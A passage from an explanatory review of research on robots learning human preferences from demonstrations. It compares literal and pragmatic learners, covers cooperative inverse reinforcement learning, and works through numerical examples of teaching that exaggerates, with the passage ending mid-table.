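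Each of the 27 participants used one version. The participants the arm guided were more successful than the trial-and-error group at all three object placements, and more successful than the readers at the two placements where the objects were closer together. Eight of the nine guided participants adapted within one or two attempts. The ninth found the arm's interventions confusing and pushed the joystick the opposite way to cancel them.

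The habit hardly transferred when the objects were in a new place and the assistance was switched off. The robot's confidence in the right target, calculated from people's inputs, was only 2% to 4% higher than before the training, whichever version they had used. The researchers suggest that people saw no need to exaggerate for a robot that was only following their commands. That would fit the grid experiments, where people added detours when they had an observer to inform.

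Exaggeration helped here even though the system had a literal model of people, because the system was choosing between two targets and had no reward weights to distort. If a company kept the joystick recordings and later used them to train a reward model, the exaggeration could distort that model's weights, because the data would include the exaggerated inputs but not the reason for them.

### Robots trained on people's demonstrations

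The large body of work on robots that imitate human operators is the obvious place to check whether learned policies inherit teachers' emphasis. Operators hesitate, move slowly and repeat themselves, and several recent studies have examined how these habits affect what the robots learn.

In *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025) trained policies for nine simulated two-armed tasks, such as putting a glass on a rack, using 214 to 616 human demonstrations per task. The demonstrations often contained short pauses before a difficult manoeuvre. The policies paused in similar places, and sometimes never started moving again. Such idling occurred in 84.9% of failed episodes. The policies varied their actions much less while idle than at other times, which suggests that they kept predicting the same useless movement. One would expect this from an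 imitator trained on many frames of pausing and few of starting to move again.

When Chen and colleagues removed small movements from the training data and made the robot execute longer action sequences between observations, idling fell to 3.5% of failures, but overall performance often got worse. The small movements tended to occur where the task required precision, so a filter that removes apparent mannerisms may also remove skill.

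A robot's idling is weak evidence that its teacher hesitated, because idling can have other causes. When a real robot hand had to plug in a connector, 90% of the base policy's failures involved idling, although its training data came from an expert policy in simulation and contained no pauses. Chen and colleagues attribute the idling to the gap between simulation and reality.

The evidence on speed is similarly mixed. *DemoSpeedup* (2025) assumes that imitating robots are slow mainly because human demonstrations are slow. It observes that even operators with more than 100 hours of practice can't steer robot arms as fluently as they use their own hands. In *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested part of this assumption. They trained one policy on a large collection of demonstrations and another on only the fastest episodes, which were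 50% faster than the collection as a whole. The second policy ran only 7% faster than the first, so the size of a habit in the data doesn't show how strongly a policy will inherit it.

Their own method keeps the path of each demonstration and replaces its timing with the pace of faster demonstrators. With this method and a new controller, a real robot stacked cups in 3.50 seconds instead of 6.02 and succeeded in 29 of 30 trials. A policy trained only on the fastest quarter of the demonstrations succeeded in 9 of 30. Much of the original time was evidently unnecessary for the task. The method also removes pauses, so it would delete any that a teacher made for effect. It would keep detours, loops and wide margins, because those are part of the path.

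*How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) compares three ways of demonstrating the same manipulation tasks: guiding the arm by hand, steering it with a joystick and using hand gestures. It measures demonstration time, workload, common teaching errors and whether the robot can replay the recorded movement. Replay involves no learned policy, so the comparison can't show which habits a policy would learn.

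None of these studies separates teaching emphasis from ordinary inefficiency. An operator may move slowly because the interface is awkward, the grasp is difficult, they are new to the job, or they want the robot to notice something, and the recordings look much the same. Operators are teaching in a loose sense, since they know a robot will learn from the data, but after hundreds of demonstrations of putting a glass on a rack, they may no longer be thinking about the learner. To isolate the effect of teaching, researchers would have to ask the same operators to perform a task normally and to demonstrate it for a learner, using the same interface, and then train a policy on each set of recordings. No such experiment has turned up, nor has a direct measurement of how much of a teacher's deliberate emphasis carries over into a deployed robot's behavior.

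In simulation, the separation is easy because the researcher builds the teacher. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, trained two artificial teachers to arrange three blocks with a robot arm. The only difference was that one teacher earned an extra reward whenever its goal could be inferred correctly from its own movements. If the red and green blocks are close together and the goal is to have blue next to green, an ordinary teacher may bring blue over to the pair, which could also mean "blue next to red". The teacher with the extra reward moves green away from red and over to blue. In 500 deliberately ambiguous situations, 9% of this teacher's demonstrations were ambiguous, compared with 64% of the ordinary teacher's.

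A literal learner did better with the teaching demonstrations. With 100 demonstrations per goal, it inferred the goal correctly 49.6% of the time instead of 30.9%, and it could reach 62.7% of goals instead of 50.2%. The overall score, the product of these two rates, rose from 0.15 to 0.31. With 1,000 demonstrations per goal, the scores were closer, at 0.76 against 0.70. With 100 demonstrations per goal, a learner that also earned a reward for making its own goals easy to infer scored higher, at 0.62.

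This is a real benefit for a literal learner, but in a setting where the learner could hardly have formed a false preference. It chose among 35 known goals, the teacher told it whether each guess was right, and it discarded the demonstrations it had misread. It gave every recorded step in the remaining demonstrations a reward of 4, while the most it could earn from the blocks themselves was 3. Movements the teacher added purely for clarity also earned 4 points, which could have made the learner's own movements roundabout. The experiment scored only whether the blocks ended up in the right arrangement, so a needlessly long route would not have lowered the score.

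## How would a learner that expects teaching read the same demonstration?

The false preferences and odd policies described so far come from a learner that can explain a detour only as a mistake or as a sign that the demonstrator values something along the way. A pragmatic learner can also consider that the demonstrator wanted an observer to notice something. To do this, it needs a model of how people behave when they teach.

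### From a doer to a pragmatic learner

Ho and colleagues build this learner in four steps, each of which uses the one before. In a version condensed to whole paths, the steps are:

1. A doer chooses a path for its reward: P_do(path | w) ∝ exp(β · R(path))
2. A literal observer applies Bayes' rule to the doer: b_lit(w | path) ∝ P_do(path | w) · P(w)
3. A teacher plans for the literal observer: P_show(path | w) ∝ exp(β · [R(path) + κ · (b_lit(w | path) − P(w))])
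4. A pragmatic learner applies Bayes' rule to the teacher: b_prag(w | path) ∝ P_show(path | w) · P(w)

R(path) is the path's reward under the weights w, and κ is the teacher's weight on the observer's belief, as before. A literal learner stops after step 2.

A learner that scores single actions instead of whole paths has to track two beliefs: its own and that of the literal observer the teacher has in mind (Ho et al., 2018). The second belief lets the learner make sense of loops. In the orange-tile example with a penalty of 1 point per lap, a pragmatic learner expects two laps and an exit, while a literal learner counts the laps as two separate sacrifices.

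The steps could continue with a teacher who plans for a pragmatic learner, and so on. Ho and colleagues mostly stop at four steps because models of this kind usually get their predictive power from the first few.

### One detour, read both ways

In the blue-tile grid, the direct path has 4 steps, and the detour has 8 steps and crosses 3 blue tiles. Suppose the learner considers only two weights for blue, 0 and 2, and initially gives them equal probability, then observes one detour.

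At a precision of 1, a doer takes the detour with probability 0.018 if blue is worth 0, and 0.88 if blue is worth 2. The literal learner therefore calculates

P(w = 2 | detour) = 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.018) = 98%

Now suppose the learner assumes it is watching a teacher, who would take the detour with probability 0.8 if blue is worth 0 and 0.9 if blue is worth 2:

P(w = 2 | detour) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 53%

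The pragmatic learner has found out almost nothing. It doesn't know that blue is neutral, but it no longer concludes that blue is prized, which can be enough to change a robot's behavior. A robot that acts on its average estimate values blue at 1.96 after the literal reading and 1.06 after the pragmatic one. The earlier threshold for circling was 1.45 at a discount of 5% per step, so the literal robot circles and the pragmatic robot finishes the task.

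More lessons can move the pragmatic learner's estimate either way, depending on small differences in how often the teacher takes the detour. The probability of weight 2 falls to 39% if the teacher takes the detour in eight of ten separate lessons, and rises to 76% if the teacher takes it in all ten. Both results depend on the gap between detour probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, which somebody had to assume or measure.

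### Which pupil does the teacher have in mind?

The four steps produce numbers like these only if the teacher has a particular kind of pupil in mind. Suppose the teacher thinks the pupil is unsure whether blue is harmless (0) or dangerous (−2). A detour over blue is then strong evidence to the pupil that blue is harmless. With κ at about 10.7, the formula in step 3 gives an 80% chance that a teacher who knows blue is worth 0 will take the detour, and a chance of more than 99% if blue is worth 2. Replacing the assumed 90% with that last figure would raise the learner's answer from 53% to 56%.

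The result reverses if the teacher imagines a pupil who considers the same two values as the learner, 0 and 2. A detour would convince that pupil that blue is worth 2, so a teacher who knows blue is worth 0 almost always goes straight to the goal. With κ at 10, this teacher takes the detour only about three times in a million. A pragmatic learner who expects this teacher and sees a detour makes the same mistake as the literal learner, but with even more confidence, becoming virtually certain that blue is worth 2.

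To avoid inferring a false preference, a learner that expects teaching therefore also has to know which mistakes the teacher thought the pupil might make. People who teach a robot may well imagine a pupil with common sense, who could wonder whether a tile is dangerous but wouldn't suspect that anyone collects blue tiles for their own sake.

Ho and colleagues call it *deviation attribution* when the learner attributes an odd action to the wish to inform, which explains the drop from 98% to 53%. They call it *inferential amplification* when the learner gives evidence more weight because it thinks somebody produced it on purpose, which explains the rise from 98% to near certainty.

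### A learner that is unsure whether it is being taught

A robot often doesn't know whether a person is teaching, but it can infer this together with the weights. Ho and colleagues call this kind of learner an uncertain pragmatic observer.

Suppose the learner gives even odds to showing and doing, and even odds to the two weights. Each of the four combinations then starts at 25%. After one detour:

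| Combination | Probability of the detour | Belief after the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Showing, blue worth 2 | 0.9 | 34.6% |
| Doing, blue worth 2 | 0.88 | 33.9% |
| Showing, blue worth 0 | 0.8 | 30.8% |
| Doing, blue worth 0 | 0.018 | 0.7% |

The learner now assigns a probability of about 69% to weight 2 and about 65% to having been taught. The detour is evidence of teaching only because someone who is indifferent to blue and just doing the task would hardly ever take it. Someone who loves blue would take it whether or not anyone was watching.

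This learner's average estimate for blue is 1.37, just under the 1.45 at which the robot would start circling. Suspecting teaching has much less effect if the learner starts with only a 10% belief that it is being taught, in which case it ends up giving 90% to weight 2. Consistent emphasis also moves the learner back towards the literal answer. If it again starts from even odds but sees a detour in each of ten lessons, it ends up giving 85% to weight 2.

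Ho and colleagues ran an uncertain observer on people's demonstrations from their two grid experiments. The observer's belief that a demonstrator was trying to inform was higher for showers than for doers, by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the coloured tiles and 0.17 for the jumpers. Both differences were statistically significant, so the movements contain some sign of teaching, but a difference of 0.09 is weak evidence for deciding how to read a particular person's demonstration. Human pupils usually have better evidence, because a teacher looks at them or calls their name.

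### What children do with "Look, watch this"

Developmental psychologists have varied such cues while keeping the demonstration nearly the same. Ho and colleagues compared their literal and pragmatic observers with the results of three published studies.

In an experiment by Butler and Markman (2012), an adult tidied up a table in front of three- and four-year-olds. A wooden block that the children had heard called a "blicket" ended up on some paperclips, which stuck to it magnetically. Some children saw the adult apparently drop the block and say "Oops!" Others saw the adult place it there on purpose without addressing them, and a third group first heard "Look, watch this." The children could then play with blickets that were not magnetic. Four-year-olds who had heard the invitation explored the blickets more and tried more often to pick up paperclips than the other two groups, which did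 not detectably differ. The three-year-olds did not show this pattern.

To a literal observer, placing the block on the paperclips looks like noise, since it doesn't help to clear the table. The clips stick, which is some evidence that the block is magnetic, but no better evidence than if the adult had slipped. A pragmatic observer can explain the odd placement as an attempt to show something. This observer also gives more weight to the sticking, because the adult evidently meant the child to see it. Both effects favour the conclusion that the block is magnetic, which is true of the one the adult used.

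Hernik and Csibra (2015) found that a communicative cue can also make learning last longer. Infants watched somebody put an upturned flower pot over a banana, and the banana came out peeled. A pot of another colour "unpeeled" bananas. Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect. If the demonstrator had addressed them, they kept looking longer at test videos in which a pot left a banana in the wrong state. Otherwise, the difference appeared in the first test trials and then faded. The model reproduces this as a strong inference when the demonstrator addresses the infants and a weak one when they are not addressed.

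In another of their studies, the demonstrator addressed the infants but the banana didn't change, so a literal reading of the demonstration supported no inference that this cue could strengthen. The infants' looking times showed no detectable difference between the test videos.

Király and colleagues (2013) studied the case closest to the problem of needless actions. Infants watched an adult with a blanket use the adult's own head to switch on a light. The adult's hands were either busy holding the blanket or lying free on the table. The experimenters also varied whether the adult called the infant's name and made eye contact first. Neither factor had a significant effect alone, but the combination did. When the adult had addressed the infants, more of them copied the head touch if the adult's hands had been free than if they had been busy. Without that contact, the experimenters detected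 no difference.

A literal observer who sees an adult with free hands switch on a light with their head can conclude either that the head is the better tool or that the adult chose badly. Since the head seemed an unlikely tool to begin with, the observer's opinion changes only a little. A pragmatic observer reasons that the adult went out of their way to show the head touch, so the head must matter. If the adult's hands were busy, the pragmatic observer concludes that the lesson is how to switch on the light, which a free hand can do.

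These three comparisons show that the same small model can describe quite different experiments. They are weaker as tests of the model, because Ho and colleagues built a separate set of candidate explanations for each study after its results were known. The main patterns generally held across the range of settings they checked. The model could treat the three-year-olds as literal observers, but it doesn't predict the age at which children become pragmatic observers.

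### Can expecting teaching increase needless copying?

The adult whose hands were free could have used one, so the infants who copied the head touch were copying an unnecessary action. Psychologists call faithful copying of actions with no apparent causal purpose *overimitation*. Ho and colleagues note that humans appear to be the only primates that do it. They present their framework as an extension of earlier attempts to explain overimitation as rational inference. In one of these, Buchsbaum and colleagues (2011) studied how statistical and pedagogical evidence influences the action sequences that children imitate.

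A constructed example shows how the inference works. An adult taps a box and then pulls a lever, and the box opens. The learner thinks it equally likely that the tap is necessary or needless. If it is necessary, everybody taps. If it is needless, suppose a doer still taps out of habit one time in five, while a careful teacher does so one time in twenty:

literal: 1 / (1 + 0.20) = 83% that the tap is necessary

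pragmatic: 1 / (1 + 0.05) = 95%

The pragmatic learner copies the tap with more confidence because it assumes the teacher leaves out anything irrelevant. This assumption is justified if the teacher follows the model, but it misleads the learner if the teacher tapped to keep the learner's attention, as parents seem to do with infants. Similarly, a pragmatic kitchen machine might correctly treat three rounds of washing as emphasis, or wrongly conclude that clean hands need exactly three rounds.

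A learner can avoid this error if it models the teacher as using emphasis, repetition and attention-getting for their own sake.

### Teaching as a game with shared rewards

Researchers have also built machines that expect people to teach. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. Nobody has to tell the human to teach or the robot to learn, because both raise the shared reward.

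In their example, the task is to make paperclips and staples. The human makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 points and a staple 0.51. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, for 1.02 points. The robot would infer a preference for staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, for 1 point, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. This choice loses 0.02 points on the human's items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

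A literal robot that sees a person make one of each item infers that the two are worth exactly the same, because someone who wasn't teaching would otherwise make two of the better one. A robot that expects teaching infers only that a paperclip is worth between 0.446 and 0.554 points. Both robots then make 50 of each, so the literal robot's false precision does no harm here, though it could if the robot later had finer choices to make.

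Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that acting as an expert is not always the best way to teach, even when the robot expects an expert. They conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations "optimized for fast learning".

The main experiment pairs a teaching demonstrator with a literal learner. A simulated human moved across a grid whose reward depended on 3 or 10 features, and a maximum-entropy IRL robot inferred each feature's weight. An expert demonstrator went straight to the place with the highest reward and stayed there, while a teaching demonstrator also visited other rewarding places. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of weights, the robot lost less reward and estimated the weights more accurately after the teaching demonstrations (p < .0001 on every measure).

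The robot was the same in both conditions, so the improvement came entirely from the demonstrator. The demonstrator calculated which feature counts the robot's algorithm would predict under the true weights, then chose a path with similar counts. Since the algorithm infers weights by comparing counts, a demonstration designed this way is unlikely to create a false preference. A person who circles on blue to teach another person lacks this advantage because they don't make that calculation.

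The robot also did best when it assumed the teacher was moderately precise. It learned nothing from the demonstration if it expected random behaviour. If it expected perfect behaviour, many different rewards predicted the same path, so the teacher could not show the robot which one was correct.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) changes the robot as well. In its cooking example, a human wants soup, but the robot initially believes the goal is salad. When the human waits, the literal robot fails to work out what the human wants. The pragmatic robot reasons that somebody who wanted salad would have added spinach instead of waiting, so it switches to soup. The human's actions are identical in both cases, but only the pragmatic robot completes the recipe.

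In a version with four possible recipes, the cooperative method clearly outperformed standard IRL when the human's precision was 2.5 or 5. At a precision of 5, the cooperative method did substantially better with a noisy human than standard IRL did with a perfectly rational one. The advantage depends on the human choosing fairly reliably, because a pause carries little information if the human often pauses by accident.

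A recent successor identifies a limit on what a literal robot can learn from one action, however reliable it thinks the human is. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, consider a human and a robot who take turns adding blocks. Shape A needs the next block at the side. Shape B needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. If the human puts a block at the side and the robot's initial belief in A was b, even a literal robot that assumes perfect rationality can raise that belief only to

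2b / (1 + b)

A robot that starts with a 20% belief in A reaches only 33%, so it still gives B the higher probability, puts the next block on top and builds the wrong shape. Putting the first block on top would not have helped the human, because that fits only B. If the robot's starting belief in A is below one third, the human has no move that prevents the mistake. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term, meaning the human can't correct it in time.

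A robot that expects teaching infers that a human who wanted B could have made that clear by putting the block on top, so it takes the side placement as evidence for A. The literal robot underestimated A for the same reason that it drew too weak a conclusion from the teacher who kept off the grass in the earlier example.

In these games, the goals come from a known list, and the human makes progress on the task while teaching. The results show that pragmatic inference can recover information missed by a robot that reads the demonstrations literally. The games don't test whether it keeps the robot from inferring false preferences when a teacher takes a detour that loses reward.

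### A learner that practises being understood

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues use the word "pragmatic" differently in their experiments with block-stacking robots. Their learner rewards itself when it can infer its own goal from its movements. It then uses its own policy to guess the goals behind the teacher's demonstrations. It has no model of the teacher, so it is not pragmatic in the sense of the four steps above.

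The table gives the same overall score as before, which combines inferring goals with reaching them:

| Teacher | Learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Literal | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Teaching | Literal | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary | Self-rewarding | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Teaching | Self-rewarding | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

With 100 demonstrations per goal, changing the learner helped far more than changing the teacher. The self-rewarding learner scored 0.52 even with a teacher who made no effort to be clear, so its success is poor evidence that machines need to expect teaching. The best results, however, came from changing both the learner and the teacher.

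Part of the gain comes from using the policy itself to infer goals. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues compared this method with a separate neural network trained to predict the goal from a demonstration. With 100 teaching demonstrations per goal, the network identified the correct goal 46.2% of the time and the policy-based method 69.2%. With 1,000, the rates were 82.0% and 84.7%. The researchers note that the network would be easier to apply to an unlimited set of goals, since the policy-based method has to calculate a probability for every possible goal.

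### The computing cost

A pragmatic learner has to solve the teacher's planning problem before it can interpret the teacher's actions. That problem is much larger than a doer's, because the teacher plans over the observer's beliefs as well as positions on the grid.

The coloured-tile experiment uses a grid of 25 tiles with three colours and eight possible reward functions. A literal learner needs the value of each position under each reward function, or 200 values. If the observer's belief gives each reward function a probability in steps of 10%, there are 19,448 possible beliefs. The teacher's plan then covers 486,200 combinations of position and belief for each reward function. A fourth colour doubles the number of reward functions to 16 and raises the number of beliefs to about 3.3 million.

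Ho and colleagues kept the computation manageable by planning only over beliefs an observer was likely to reach and rounding every other belief to the nearest of these. This works for small grids with a short list of rewards.

Cooperative IRL is harder still because it plans for both players together. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for a single decision-maker who can't see the true reward. Solving it is exponentially easier than the general problem of coordinating two agents with private information. But at each step the planner still has to choose a rule that gives the human's move under every possible reward. With four moves and eight rewards, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 such rules.

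*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) removes an exponential factor from the computation required by changing the step that computes the value of each situation. For comparison, choosing a move separately for each of the eight rewards involves only 32 options. The new method also allows for humans who are not perfectly rational. The paper tests the idea with people who cook alongside two virtual robots, one trained by cooperative IRL and one by standard IRL, but describes this as a "very preliminary" investigation of whether people really teach in such a game.

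Even with an exponential saving, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider general planning over beliefs intractable while a robot is running. Their algorithm avoids such planning by covering only games in which one human action can be enough to identify the goal. For those games, they prove that one pass through a hierarchy much like the four steps above gives an optimal strategy for the whole game.

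The optimal strategies also assume that the human and the robot have agreed beforehand how each will act and interpret the other, a problem that faster computation can't solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call programming both players in this way "clearly infeasible in reality". A designer can skip the planning by measuring how often real teachers take a given detour and putting those frequencies into Bayes' rule, as in the example with 0.8 and 0.9. The calculation then takes no longer than a literal reading, but the designer needs data from teachers whose true preferences are already known.

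## Is it safer to read demonstrations literally or as teaching?

A designer often can't know whether people will teach a robot or just do the task in front of it, so the designer has to risk either reading teaching literally or reading ordinary demonstrations as teaching. The main published experiments support reading demonstrations literally. A learner that did so learned more from teaching demonstrations than from ordinary ones, and in one comparison it did at least as well on teaching demonstrations as a learner built to expect them.

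### Better lessons for machines and people

In 2016, Ho and colleagues ran Maximum-Likelihood IRL, a standard literal algorithm, on the paths from their coloured-tile experiment. On average, the reward weights it learned were closer to the true ones when the demonstrators were showing than when they were doing, for both human and simulated demonstrators. The paper charts these averages but gives no significance test for them.

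The improvement probably comes from the tiles that a doer never touches. When a doer crosses only one of two safe colours, the algorithm gets little evidence about the other, and may even count the doer's absence from it as weak evidence of danger. A teacher tends to visit both. Exaggeration can lead the algorithm to infer a value that a colour doesn't have, but it also supplies true information that efficient behaviour leaves out.

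People benefit too. In an experiment first reported in 2018, Ho and colleagues showed new participants the same 464 demonstrations, eight from each of the original 58 people. Each observer watched one animated demonstration, judged whether each of the three colours was safe or dangerous, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Observers won 5 cents for each correct answer and lost 5 for each wrong one. The researchers told half of the observers that their partner knew about them and was trying to show them the colours. Each combination of demonstration and instruction had two observers, making 1,856 in all.

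Observers' odds of answering correctly were about 1.5 times higher when they watched someone who had been showing (p < .001), and about 1.14 times higher when they were told that their partner was teaching (p < .05). For an observer who would otherwise be right 80% of the time, the first effect raises accuracy to about 86% and the second to about 82%.

A better demonstration raised confidence by 3.3 points, and the instruction raised it by 3.6. Expecting to be taught therefore increased confidence about as much as a real lesson did, but it improved people's answers much less.

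The fuller analysis by Ho and colleagues found no significant interaction between the two factors (p = .52). Its coefficients imply that the instruction slightly helped even observers watching a doer, with an odds ratio of about 1.09, although the uncertainty range includes a small harm. People who wrongly believed they were being taught did not do noticeably worse. Such mistakes affect robots more, as the next results show.

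### A ranking of four pairings

Milli and Dragan ask which mistake is worse, reading a teacher literally or reading a doer as a teacher. Their answer is a theorem about games in which a human and a robot share one payoff, U. The payoff can be the reward that the robot goes on to earn or the accuracy of its inference. The game has two possible humans and two possible robots:

- H₀, the literal human, just does the task.
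- R₀, the literal robot, makes the best possible response to H₀.
- H₁, the teaching human, does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does.
- R₁, the pragmatic robot, makes the best possible response to H₁.

The theorem ranks the four pairings:

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. R₁ is the best response to H₁, so R₀ can't do better than R₁ with the teacher.
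2. H₁ does at least as well as H₀ when the robot is R₀.
3. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so R₁ can't do better than R₀ with the doer.

Of the two mismatched pairings, the one with the literal robot, U(H₁, R₀), does at least as well as the one with the pragmatic robot, U(H₀, R₁). The proof doesn't depend on grids, features or Bayes' rule, and it holds even if the human is irrational, as long as the second line still holds. Milli and Dragan note that the same argument works at higher levels of the hierarchy, so a pragmatic robot is safer in this sense than one designed for people who plan for a pragmatic robot.

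"Safer" here only compares the two mismatched pairings, which contain different humans, whereas a designer chooses only the robot. Suppose, in keeping with the ranking, that the pragmatic robot's payoff is 1.00 with a teacher and 0.50 with a doer, and the literal robot's is 0.60 with a teacher and 0.55 with a doer. Choosing the literal robot then loses 0.40 when the person is a teacher, while choosing the pragmatic robot loses only 0.05 when the person is a doer. The pragmatic robot therefore has the higher average payoff if more than one person in nine teaches.

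The theorem guarantees that the literal robot has the better worst case, 0.55 against 0.50 in this example. A designer who cares about average performance also needs to know how common teaching is and how large the gaps are, which the ranking doesn't show.

### Teaching for a different pupil

For exaggerated demonstrations, the proof's most important assumption is that the teacher's changes do not lower the payoff with *this* literal robot (second line). Someone who teaches in a way that a child would understand doesn't count as H₁ unless the teaching also helps the robot's algorithm.

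The blue-tile grid shows what happens otherwise. The robot considers two equally likely weights for blue, 0 and 2. As before, a doer takes the detour over blue 1.8% of the time if the weight is 0 and 88% of the time if it is 2. A teacher who imagines a pupil that might be afraid of blue takes it 80% and 90% of the time. The pragmatic robot knows those two frequencies. Each robot watches one trip and reports its average estimate of the weight, which gives these average squared errors (lower is better):

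| Demonstrator | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Doer | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Teacher | 1.70 | 0.98 |

The first and third lines of the proof still hold, because each robot does better than the other with the human it expects. The second fails because teaching raises the literal robot's error from 0.25 to 1.70. This reverses the comparison between the mismatches, so reading the teacher literally is now the worse mistake. A robot that ignored the demonstration and always answered 1 would have an error of 1.00, which is lower than the literal robot's.

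Suppose the same teacher is paired with a literal robot that considers only 0 and −2 as possible weights for blue. A doer goes straight to the goal under either weight, so the robot learns almost nothing from watching one and has an error of 0.99. The teacher still takes the detour 80% of the time when blue is harmless and avoids it when blue is dangerous, so watching the teacher lowers the error to 0.59. This robot satisfies the premise because it considers a different list of rewards, while the teacher's behavior is unchanged.

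The premise can also hold for one task and fail for another, because the robot's reward depends on the grid where it is used. For example, a lesson might correctly teach a robot to avoid red tiles, when a doer's demonstration would have left it unsure about them, but also give it the false weight of 1.8 on blue. On a grid with a red tile in the way and no blue, the lesson saves 2 points. On a grid with a strip of blue next to the goal, the robot circles forever and gets a true total of −20 instead of 9. The lesson raises the average true reward only if fewer than about 6% of grids have such a strip, so a test on a handful of ordinary grids could easily miss the problem.

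A teacher who knows how the robot learns may still lose track of what it has already learned. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni (2026) simulated teachers who chose pairs of paths and told a robot which path in each pair was better. A teacher with perfect knowledge of the robot's beliefs needed about half as many rounds as a robot that chose its own questions. This advantage shrank when four teachers took turns without seeing one another's lessons, because they used rounds to teach things the robot had already learned.

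In the theoretical analysis, every comparison is correct, so an out-of-date teacher wastes time but doesn't mislead the learner. A learner that takes a demonstration literally, however, can misinterpret an action that the teacher chose for a good reason.

People may adapt their teaching to what they believe about a robot rather than to how it actually learns. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* bases part of its case for pragmatic robots on the claim that people will naturally attribute beliefs and intentions to their robotic collaborators. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, found some support for this in a preliminary review of 20 papers. In three of the studies, the robot was not learning, but its scripted movements and gaze still led people to exaggerate their actions and adjust their timing.

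That is evidence that people teach robots, but it weakens the theorem's premise. If people exaggerate for a machine that learns nothing, they are responding to how it looks and moves, so there is little reason to expect their exaggerations to suit whatever algorithm later processes the recordings.

### The test on human demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested their ranking on the same coloured-tile data. Both robots started by assigning equal probability to each of the experiment's eight reward functions. After each demonstration, each robot guessed the most probable reward function, and the researchers counted how often the guess was exactly right.

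As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot with doers was significantly less accurate than the literal robot with teachers. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one when people were teaching. That difference was not significant, and it is the opposite of what the theorem requires of a robot that responds optimally to its teacher. From best to worst, the four pairings were:

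| Robot | People |
|---|---|
| Literal | Teaching |
| Pragmatic | Teaching |
| Literal | Doing |
| Pragmatic | Doing |

Taken at face value, this ranking means the literal robot is the better choice whatever people are doing. The difference between the robots in the top two rows isn't significant, but that doesn't establish that they are equally good with teachers.

With simulated people, the pragmatic robot did better than the literal one on teaching demonstrations, as expected. It must therefore have had trouble with real teachers because they differ in some way from the model of teaching it relied on.

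One possible source is the settings of that model. Milli and Dragan describe the model as fitted to human data, but they took its settings from the 2018 paper, in which Ho and colleagues chose them to make the simulated paths look like human ones. A literal robot needs two settings, the doer's discount rate and noise. A pragmatic robot needs five: those two for the doer that the teacher's pupil supposedly imagines, another two for the teacher, and the weight κ on the pupil's belief.

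Some of the values a pragmatic robot needs are hard to observe. In the 2018 simulations, the doers had a noise level of 0.08, at which they would almost never choose an action worth one point less than another. The teacher imagined a pupil who expected a noise level of 3.0, at which a doer would choose the worse action 72% as often as the better one. The robot has to get this second figure roughly right, even though nobody behaves according to it.

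### Teachers who don't always teach

Milli and Dragan suspected that some people in the teaching condition were just doing the task, so they checked whether the doing model or the teaching model better described each person. The doing model fit better for 89.7% of people in the doing condition, while the teaching model fit better for only 70.0% of people in the teaching condition.

They then simulated a group in which 70% of people taught and the rest did the task. The pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. If the pragmatic robot was right about nearly all of the teachers, it must have been right about only two-thirds of the people doing the task.

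A second version let each person switch between teaching and doing from one move to the next. The best single estimate for the whole group was that people followed the teaching model on half of their moves. Simulating everyone with that estimate left the pragmatic robot at 97%. But individuals varied a lot, with their estimates somewhat clustered towards all teaching or all doing. Simulating each person with their own estimate brought the robot down to 90% again, so the group estimate had overstated how well it would do.

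Even a mixture with 1% or 99% teaching described people far better than either pure model. If the teaching model gives a move a probability of one in a million and the doing model gives it one half, a mixture with 1% doing gives it about 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the teaching model's probability. One such move can dominate the fit of a whole path. The improvement may therefore come more from a few moves to which a pure model assigns almost no probability than from people actually alternating between teaching and doing.

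The mixtures don't explain the whole result. In these simulations, a pragmatic robot with 90% accuracy still beat the literal robot, but with real people it didn't. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the teaching model in other, unknown ways, and that these departures affect the literal robot less. They consider this a stronger reason to prefer the literal robot than its ability to handle people who don't teach.

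Some of the departures may resemble the swerves in the first experiment of 2016, where teachers zigzagged towards a goal in ways the model of teaching could not explain. A pragmatic robot interprets every such move as an attempt to teach. A literal robot may also misread these moves, but it assumes less about why people make them.

### Better predictions, worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pragmatic robot by giving it the mixture model, which predicts real teachers much better, but the robot's accuracy did not improve. They explain that one model can be better than another at predicting behaviour from rewards but worse at inferring rewards from behaviour, and prove it with an example of nine observations.

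In blue-tile terms, suppose blue is either neutral or prized, and a demonstrator goes straight to the goal, takes one detour over blue, or makes laps on it. The nine observations are:

| True reward | Straight | Detour | Laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue is neutral | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue is prized | 0 | 2 | 4 |

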